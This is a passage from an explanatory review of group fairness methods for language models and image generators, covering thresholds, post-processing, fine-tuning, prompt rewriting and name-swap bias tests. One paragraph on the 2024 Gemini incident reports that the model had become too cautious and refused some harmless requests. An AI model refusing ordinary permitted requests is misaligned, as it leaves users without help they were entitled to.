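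*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) compared prompt instructions with post-processing for classifying toxic comments. Google's PaLM 2 S wrongly flagged harmless comments about Muslims 1.89 times as often as harmless comments about Christians, and those about Jewish people 1.48 times as often. The researchers then tested three versions of a request to be "as fair as possible": one general, one naming religion, and one naming the particular group. False positive rates for both groups were still about 40% higher than for comments about Christians.

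This is unsurprising, because parity is a property of a set of decisions, and a model that judges one comment at a time has no record of its own error rates. Cherepanova and colleagues' optimised instructions worked better because the search received measured selection rates after every attempt. Atwood and colleagues tried only three handwritten instructions on one model, so a similar search might have improved their results.

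Their post-processing method trains a small second model whose output changes the language model's odds. Changing the odds amounts to moving the threshold, as with the priors in naive Bayes. If the second model cuts the odds of toxicity by a third for some kind of comment, this has the same effect as raising the threshold for those comments from 0.5 to 0.6. Training penalises the second model for differences between the groups' scores on harmless comments and for departing too far from the original predictions. The second model works from the text and needs no group label at decision time.

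The correction narrowed the gap without a severe loss of accuracy. It also narrowed the gap when Atwood and colleagues applied it, without retraining, to the larger PaLM 2 L, but accuracy fell further than on the original model. Training a classifier with a fairness penalty on a model's internal representations of the comments gave a better balance between fairness and accuracy than post-processing. However, customers of commercial models usually lack access to those representations.

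### Predicting the outcome and the group together

*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) combined these ideas in a method that needs only a model's token probabilities. It also suits attribute-blind rules, because the language model estimates how likely each combination of group and outcome is for a person. The method has three steps.

First, the user writes the questions. For the Adult data, one asks whether the person earns more than $50,000. Two more ask for the person's sex, one on the assumption of a high income and the other on the assumption of a low one. The chance of each combination follows from

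P(group and outcome) = P(outcome) × P(group, given that outcome).

Next, the user puts these questions to the model for every person in a labelled dataset. Suppose that the model gives someone a 50% chance of a high income, a 60% chance of being a woman if the income is high, and an 80% chance if it is low. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
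| Woman | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Man | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In the last step, logistic regression adjusts these numbers to match the outcomes and groups in the labelled data, and a standard fairness method then trains a small classifier on the adjusted numbers. The language model never changes. One of the fairness methods was Xian and Zhao's attribute-blind post-processing. For demographic parity, it would weight the two groups' thresholds by this person's chances of being a woman or a man, which were 70% and 30% before the adjustment.

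Xian and colleagues tested the method with three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B) and one closed model, GPT-4o.

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Labelled training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | sex | 2,000 |
| ACSIncome | income above $50,000, in newer census data | race, in five categories | 10,000 |
| COMPAS | reoffending within two years | Black and white defendants | 2,000 |
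| BiasBios | which of 28 occupations a biography describes | sex | 20,000 |
| CivilComments | whether a comment is toxic | religions mentioned | 20,000 |

The method produced good combinations of accuracy and parity on all five datasets and with all four models. More capable models generally did better. For the open-weight models, Xian and colleagues also trained fair classifiers on the thousands of numbers in the model's internal representation of each case. The method usually did better than these classifiers, and sometimes better than classifiers trained on the original table.

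The method's advantage depends on how much labelled data the user has. On the Adult data, it represents each person with four numbers, compared with 97 in the prepared table and 4,096 in the internal representation of Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier with four inputs needs few training examples. Xian and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 20,000 people and found that their method outperformed the alternatives with fewer than about 1,000. With more, its results levelled off because four numbers leave out much of what is known about a person. Classifiers trained on the table then did better, and those trained on the internal representations did best with the largest training sets.

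That comparison used one dataset and two versions of Llama. The classifiers trained on the table were based on logistic regression, whereas Cruz and Hardt had found gradient boosting to be the strongest starting point for threshold adjustment on tabular data. An ordinary classifier could therefore overtake the method at a different level for a lender that uses a stronger classifier. The Adult and COMPAS records have also been public for years and may have been in the models' training data.

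Xian and colleagues then left out the questions about group and trained the fair classifier on the outcome predictions alone. Results got worse in nearly all cases, with exceptions on COMPAS, BiasBios and CivilComments. On COMPAS, the model's answers predicted race poorly, with a balanced accuracy of 66% compared with 50% for guessing, so omitting them did little harm. On BiasBios, the probabilities of the 28 occupations already predicted a person's sex with 88% balanced accuracy, so asking the model about sex added less.

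### Changing prompts, guessed groups and missing outcomes

A threshold on a language model's score applies only to the prompt and model version for which it was set. When Cruz and colleagues asked the tuned version of Yi 34B for a number instead of a multiple-choice answer, its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 72% to 48%. Xian and colleagues fit the model's answers to labelled data, which corrects for the wording of a particular prompt but has to be repeated if the wording changes.

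An update by the vendor can have the same effect even if the user changes nothing. Suppose that a lender gives group B in the example population a threshold of 0.4 and accepts 60% of its members. If a new version of the model lowers the scores of the 300 people at 0.4 to 0.38, the lender will reject them all and the selection rate will drop to 30%. Keeping a fixed version avoids this only for as long as the vendor offers that version.

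Guessing people's groups causes a different problem, because more accurate guesses about individuals can give a worse measurement of the gap that thresholds are supposed to close. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examined predictions of voters' race from their names. Adding language models' answers to a recalibrated version of a standard method, which uses surnames and neighbourhoods, classified voters more accurately, but estimates of the gaps between racial groups were further from the truth than with the original method. Recalibration alone also increased this error, so the language models were not the only cause. A lender that asks a model for the likely race of every applicant will also find it hard to describe its decisions as blind to race, even if no application form records race.

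Language models appeal to users who have little labelled data, but thresholds for equal opportunity or equalized odds require known outcomes in every group. If a lender has 500 past cases, 100 of them from the smaller group, and 40 of those 100 people repaid, only those 40 can be used to estimate the group's true positive rate. If that rate is actually 70%, the estimate will often be wrong by 7 percentage points and occasionally by 14. Demographic parity requires group labels but not outcomes, which is one reason Cherepanova and colleagues chose it. A user who chooses it for lack of outcome data cannot tell whether the additional people accepted went on to repay.

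## Open-ended text and images, 2022 to 2026

A threshold on a language model's score works when the model answers a yes-or-no question about a person or a text. But people also use chatbots and image generators to draft letters, get advice and make pictures. These uses lack most of what threshold adjustment needs, so developers and researchers have tried other methods. Some methods control who appears in generated pictures, and others measure how a chatbot's replies change with the user's name.

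### What threshold adjustment needs

Demographic parity requires a yes-or-no decision, a score to base it on, and each person's group. Equal opportunity and equalized odds also require the true outcome.

| Requirement | Loan application | Career advice | Picture of a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | accept or refuse | none | none |
| Score | chance of repayment | probabilities of single tokens | none |
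| Group | the applicant's, recorded or estimated | the user's, if the chatbot knows it | only the apparent group of an imaginary person |
| True outcome | repaid or defaulted | no agreed correct answer | none |

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study of OpenAI's models, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) say that demographic parity applies only to classification decisions, because without a decision there is no selection rate to equalize.

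A language model's token probabilities do not supply a usable score for a whole reply. Multiplying them only gives the probability of that reply:

P(reply) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

A high-probability reply is one the model often writes, and it may be good or bad for the reader. A probability cut-off would favour common wording.

The group is often unknown too. When Eloundou and colleagues wrote, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of their chats. The user may also not be the person the reply affects most. A reference letter, for example, matters more to the candidate than to the user who asks for help writing it.

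### One request under two names

Suppose Mary and John send a chatbot the same message, saying that they like biology, want to work with patients and need advice on what to train for. Over many attempts, the chatbot recommends nursing to Mary 60% of the time and medicine 40% of the time. For John, the percentages are reversed.

A developer could treat the recommended profession as a decision and adjust the token probabilities until both users see each profession half the time. But the rest of the reply may differ between them. Suppose that when the chatbot recommends medicine, it warns about the long training in half of its replies to Mary and a fifth of its replies to John. Mary then gets an unqualified recommendation of medicine in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of replies, and John in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. The developer could equalize the warnings too, but the replies might still differ in tone, detail or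 the salaries they mention. No single cut-off controls how all these choices affect the reader.

Equal opportunity is harder to apply. It requires comparing how often the chatbot recommends medicine to women and to men for whom medicine is the right choice, but nobody can say who those people are. If Mary becomes a nurse, nobody can tell from her career how she would have done as a doctor, and she might have done well at both. A lender also doesn't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but everyone agrees on what repayment is. People can disagree about which career advice was correct even if they know everything that happened afterwards.

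### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that group fairness does not carry over to general-purpose language models, and that better measurement would not change this.

Part of their argument is that a classifier can meet a parity criterion for one population and fail it for another. In the example population with groups A and B, thresholds of 0.8 and 0.6 give both groups a selection rate of 30%. In a town where group B's scores were spread like group A's, the same thresholds would accept 60% of group B. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population it might be used on. A lender can fit new thresholds for each town, but the developer of a chatbot isn't building for a particular town, and the chatbot's training text isn't a sample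 of any identifiable population.

Different uses of a model also conflict. A bank may want a model to ignore sex when it assesses a loan, but a doctor needs to know whether a patient is pregnant, and an email about a dispute at work may make little sense without the sex of the people in it. Removing the information for one purpose damages the model for another. Anthis and colleagues think that adjusting a model's knowledge for each task would require "surgical precision", which current methods lack.

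They also point out that fairness does not compose, meaning two fair models can be unfair when one feeds the other. Suppose an image generator draws women and men equally often when asked for a doctor. A language model passes requests to it and adds the word "female" to half of them, because an older generator drew almost only men. This produced about equal shares with the old generator, but with the new one, women appear in 75% of the pictures.

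The usual reply is to test each use separately, which Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) assigns much of the work to the organisations that deploy a model, because they are closer to its users. It recommends that developers study how their own choices affect fairness and disclose whom they serve. A hospital that uses a chatbot to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine has a decision, a known population and, eventually, outcomes, so it can use thresholds even though the model's developer can't.

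The two positions are therefore compatible. "Impossibility" applies to a guarantee for the model as a whole, and even that has been argued but not proved. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically, that new definitions might avoid the problem, and that nobody has measured how far a model could partly satisfy the criteria. Testing each use separately is hard because there are so many uses. Eloundou and colleagues sorted ChatGPT requests into 66 common tasks, from writing a cover letter to debugging code, but these covered only about 30% of the requests.

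### Choosing a target for pictures

Generated pictures are easier to handle than text because a developer can count who appears in them and set a target share for each group. This target resembles demographic parity, which compares acceptance rates among real applicants. Generated pictures have no applicants, so the developer has to base the target on something else.

Suppose that an image generator draws 20 women in 100 pictures of doctors, and that women make up 40% of doctors in the country.

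| Target | Women | Men | Pictures to change from a man to a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Workforce shares | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 30 |

Matching workforce shares shows the profession as it is, including any effects of past discrimination, while using equal shares presents a picture as an example of who can be a doctor. The choice matters more in a profession such as nursing. If 90% of nurses were women, matching workforce shares would leave the stereotype in place, while equal shares would show five times as many men as patients would meet. Matching workforce shares also requires choosing which workforce to match. Anthis and colleagues call it an open question whether results for "CEO" should show equal shares or follow the mix of chief executives where the user lives.

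A small test may not distinguish a generator that shows equal shares of women and men from one that matches the workforce. A result of 45 women in 100 pictures is about equally likely whether the generator's true share is 40% or 50%. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tested DALL·E 3, Emu and two Stable Diffusion models against equal shares, with 50 pictures for each of 30 professions. None was clearly closer to equal shares than the others. At the usual significance level, a profession counts as biased in that test if women appear in 17 or fewer of the 50 pictures, or in 33 or more. A generator that exactly matched a workforce with 40% women would fail the test about one time in four.

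But many generators miss both targets by a wide margin. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 pictures from four generations of Stable Diffusion, an open family of image generators, with 100 pictures for each of 20 occupations in each generation. Men appeared in 76.4% of them. On average, the share of women was 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the US workforce. Even in historically female occupations, 57.6% of the pictures showed men, which is fairly close to equal shares but far from the shares in workforces made up mainly of women.

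Newer versions were not always less biased. SDXL, one of the most widely used versions, was more skewed than both the older SD 1.5 and the newer SD 3 Medium. In a preliminary comparison, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 appeared less biased in four of five occupations. Earlier counts often covered far fewer images. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) describes a count of 99 pictures from nine generators, in which most of the doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists were men.

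### Training a generator to meet a target

Developers can change the training data, as with the weights for DALL·E 2, or train a finished generator further. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, did the second with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture is left. Their method repeats this procedure:

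1. Generate a batch of pictures from one prompt.
2. Use a classifier to estimate, for each face, the probability that it is a woman's.
3. Assign each picture a sex so that the batch meets the target share with as little change as possible.
4. Adjust the model to move each picture towards its assigned sex, with penalties for changing the rest of the picture or making the face less realistic.

Suppose four pictures have probabilities 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 of showing a woman, and the target is two women. The method assigns "woman" to the first two, so only the picture at 0.4 has to change. Threshold adjustment also changes the cases nearest the boundary first. The full method averages over many random draws from the target, because a balanced generator would not produce exactly two women in every four pictures. It also ignores pictures whose assignment is uncertain.

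Shen and colleagues trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. The gap between the shares of women and men in each occupation, averaged across occupations, fell from 0.67 to 0.23, equivalent to a change from an 84/16 split to a 62/38 split. Part of the remaining gap is chance, because with 60 pictures per occupation even a perfectly balanced generator would show an average gap of about 0.10. By comparison, adding a sentence to the prompt saying that anyone can do the job, whatever their gender, left a gap of 0.56.

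Correcting for sex alone did not reduce the racial gap, and correcting for race alone slightly widened the gap between women and men, to 0.74. Correcting for both reduced the gap between women and men to 0.16, but also unintentionally reduced the share of older people from 20% to 15%.

The method also accepts unequal targets. Shen and colleagues asked for 25% older people in every occupation while balancing sex and race, and got 24.8% on average. Before training, the average was 20%, but the share varied widely between occupations, and every generated senator was old. Training reduced the standard deviation across occupations from 26 to 9 percentage points, but individual occupations could still miss the target noticeably.

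These test results are not guarantees. On 40 prompts with more varied styles and settings, the gap between women and men was still 0.32. The target also applies to the sex the classifier detects, which can differ from the sex people see. When Shen and colleagues trained the part of the model that generates the image as well as the part that processes the prompt, the classifier labeled some faces as one sex when they looked to people like the other.

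### Rewriting the prompt

A system can also change the user's request instead of the generator. Shen and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Friedrich and colleagues that recognises an occupation in the prompt and adds a word such as "male" or "female" at random. If it adds "female" to half of the requests for a doctor and "male" to the rest, and the pictures match the prompts, about 50 of every 100 pictures will show women. The random choice fixes the expected share in advance, as thresholds fix selection rates, whatever the generator would have drawn without the added word. However, the method works only for occupations on its list.

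A general instruction to counter stereotypes does not set a specific share for each group. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared ordinary prompts with versions changed to counter stereotypes, using five generators and ten pictures for each combination of occupation and prompt. The table gives the percentage of women in the pictures from two of the generators.

| Occupation | Imagen 4: ordinary prompt | Imagen 4: changed prompt | Grok-2: ordinary prompt | Grok-2: changed prompt |
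|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 0% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Chief executive | 50% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Nurse | 100% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Athlete | 40% | 100% | 0% | 10% |

Ten pictures is a small sample, but a generator that drew women half the time on average would draw nine or more in only about one in a hundred sets of ten. All of Imagen 4's pictures of chief executives showed people who appeared white with the ordinary prompt, and none did with the changed one. The overshoot probably occurs because the generator draws each picture separately, with no count of the men it has already drawn, so the same instruction pushes every picture in the same direction.

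Google had a related problem in February 2024 with its Gemini chatbot, and switched off Gemini's pictures of people about three weeks after adding them. Gemini had drawn a range of races and both sexes even when users asked for soldiers or politicians from periods when almost all of them were white men. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics, including Elon Musk, had called the company "woke" after Gemini misrepresented the race of historical figures.

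In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want them all to be of one ethnicity, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning changed the model, the users' prompts or both, and Anthis and colleagues note that outsiders complained about the lack of information.

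A lender can apply the same thresholds to everyone who applies for the same loan. Requests to an image generator vary more. Some suit a mixed group, while others name a specific person or ethnicity, or have a historical setting that determines who should appear. A target share therefore works well only if the system applies it to the right requests.

### Steering during generation

Another approach changes the output as the model generates it, without retraining. For text, the system can adjust next-token probabilities. To lower Mary's chance of a recommendation for nursing from 60% to 50%, it divides the 3:2 odds by 1.5. This is the same arithmetic as changing the prior in naive Bayes, and it gives exact control over that one choice. Controlling the whole reply is harder, because the system has to predict from an unfinished reply how the finished one will treat the reader.

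An image generator can adjust the steps that remove noise. *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (2026) proposes aligning the mix of attributes with a target during generation, for diffusion models that take no text prompt. Such a model can use one target for all its images, which avoids the problem Gemini had in deciding which requests call for a varied mix.

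The simplest way to guarantee a given share of women and men is to check finished pictures. The system chooses a sex at random, in the desired proportions, then generates pictures until a classifier detects that sex. If 20% of the generator's pictures show women and the rest show men, a picture of a woman takes five attempts on average and a picture of a man takes 1.25, so producing equal shares requires about three attempts per picture.

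The guarantee depends on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose it is right 95% of the time for both sexes. Because the generator draws so many men, those misclassified as women make up 17% of the pictures labelled as women. A lottery with equal chances would then deliver about 42% women instead of 50%. Thresholds have a similar weakness when an organisation has to guess people's groups.

Even when each group's share of the images is exactly right, the groups may be portrayed differently. *The Digital Mirror* describes a study of 15,000 DALL·E 2 images, which found that in pictures of occupations dominated by women, women were more likely than men to be smiling or looking down. Equal shares would not remove that difference, just as equal recommendations of medicine did not remove the difference in warnings.

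### Changing only the user's name

For text, most of the progress has been in measurement. Eloundou and colleagues sent the same request to a chatbot under names common among women and names common among men. They had GPT-4o compare the two replies without telling it which reply went to which name. GPT-4o judged whether the pair matched a harmful stereotype and, if so, which reply a woman would stereotypically receive.

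Chance can produce such a pair even if the name has no effect. A chatbot that recommends nursing or medicine to everyone with equal probability will give Mary nursing and John medicine a quarter of the time. It will also do the reverse a quarter of the time. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other:

net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs.

In the earlier example, Mary hears about nursing and John about medicine in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The net rate is 20%, the same as the difference between Mary's 60% chance of hearing about nursing and John's 40%. Open-ended text lacks a yes-or-no decision, so the grader supplies one. When there are only two kinds of reply and the grader counts every mismatched pair, the net rate equals the gap in selection rates.

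The study covered six OpenAI models and 1.1 million real requests. On a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were highest for story writing, at above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1% for the others. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in reply quality between women's and men's names, or between names associated with different ethnic groups.

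Small changes in wording could matter more than these averages suggest. One user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can refer to education or engineering. The mix of the two depended on the user's name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers replaced "5" with "some".

The rates were three to twelve times lower after reinforcement learning than before. Vo and colleagues had found that the same stage of training makes a model concentrate on fewer answers. This may partly explain the drop, because a model that gives everyone the same answer can't favour anyone by name. Eloundou and colleagues warn that a chatbot that never replied would have no name bias.

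A low net rate means that the name makes little difference when everything else is the same, but women and men may still get help of different quality because they may ask about different things or write in different ways. The study used only English requests and mostly American names. GPT-4o's ratings matched people's ratings much more closely for gender (a correlation of 0.86) than for comparisons between Hispanic and white names (0.34).

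A name test also measures a gap without closing it. A developer who finds a gap has to change the training or the instructions and test again, because no setting closes the gap by a known amount. OpenAI now runs the test routinely. It ran a version on GPT-5.5 and again in 2026 on the GPT-5.6 models. The user gives a name and then makes a request, such as for a fairytale, and GPT-4o still grades the replies.

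This version has just over 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because they produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in normal use. The difficult prompts make the test sensitive to small differences, but they reflect the weaknesses of a 2024 model. A newer model could do well on them and still show bias on requests that GPT-4o mini handled well, in which case the factor of ten might also be wrong. Checking this would require new samples of real requests, like those in the original study.
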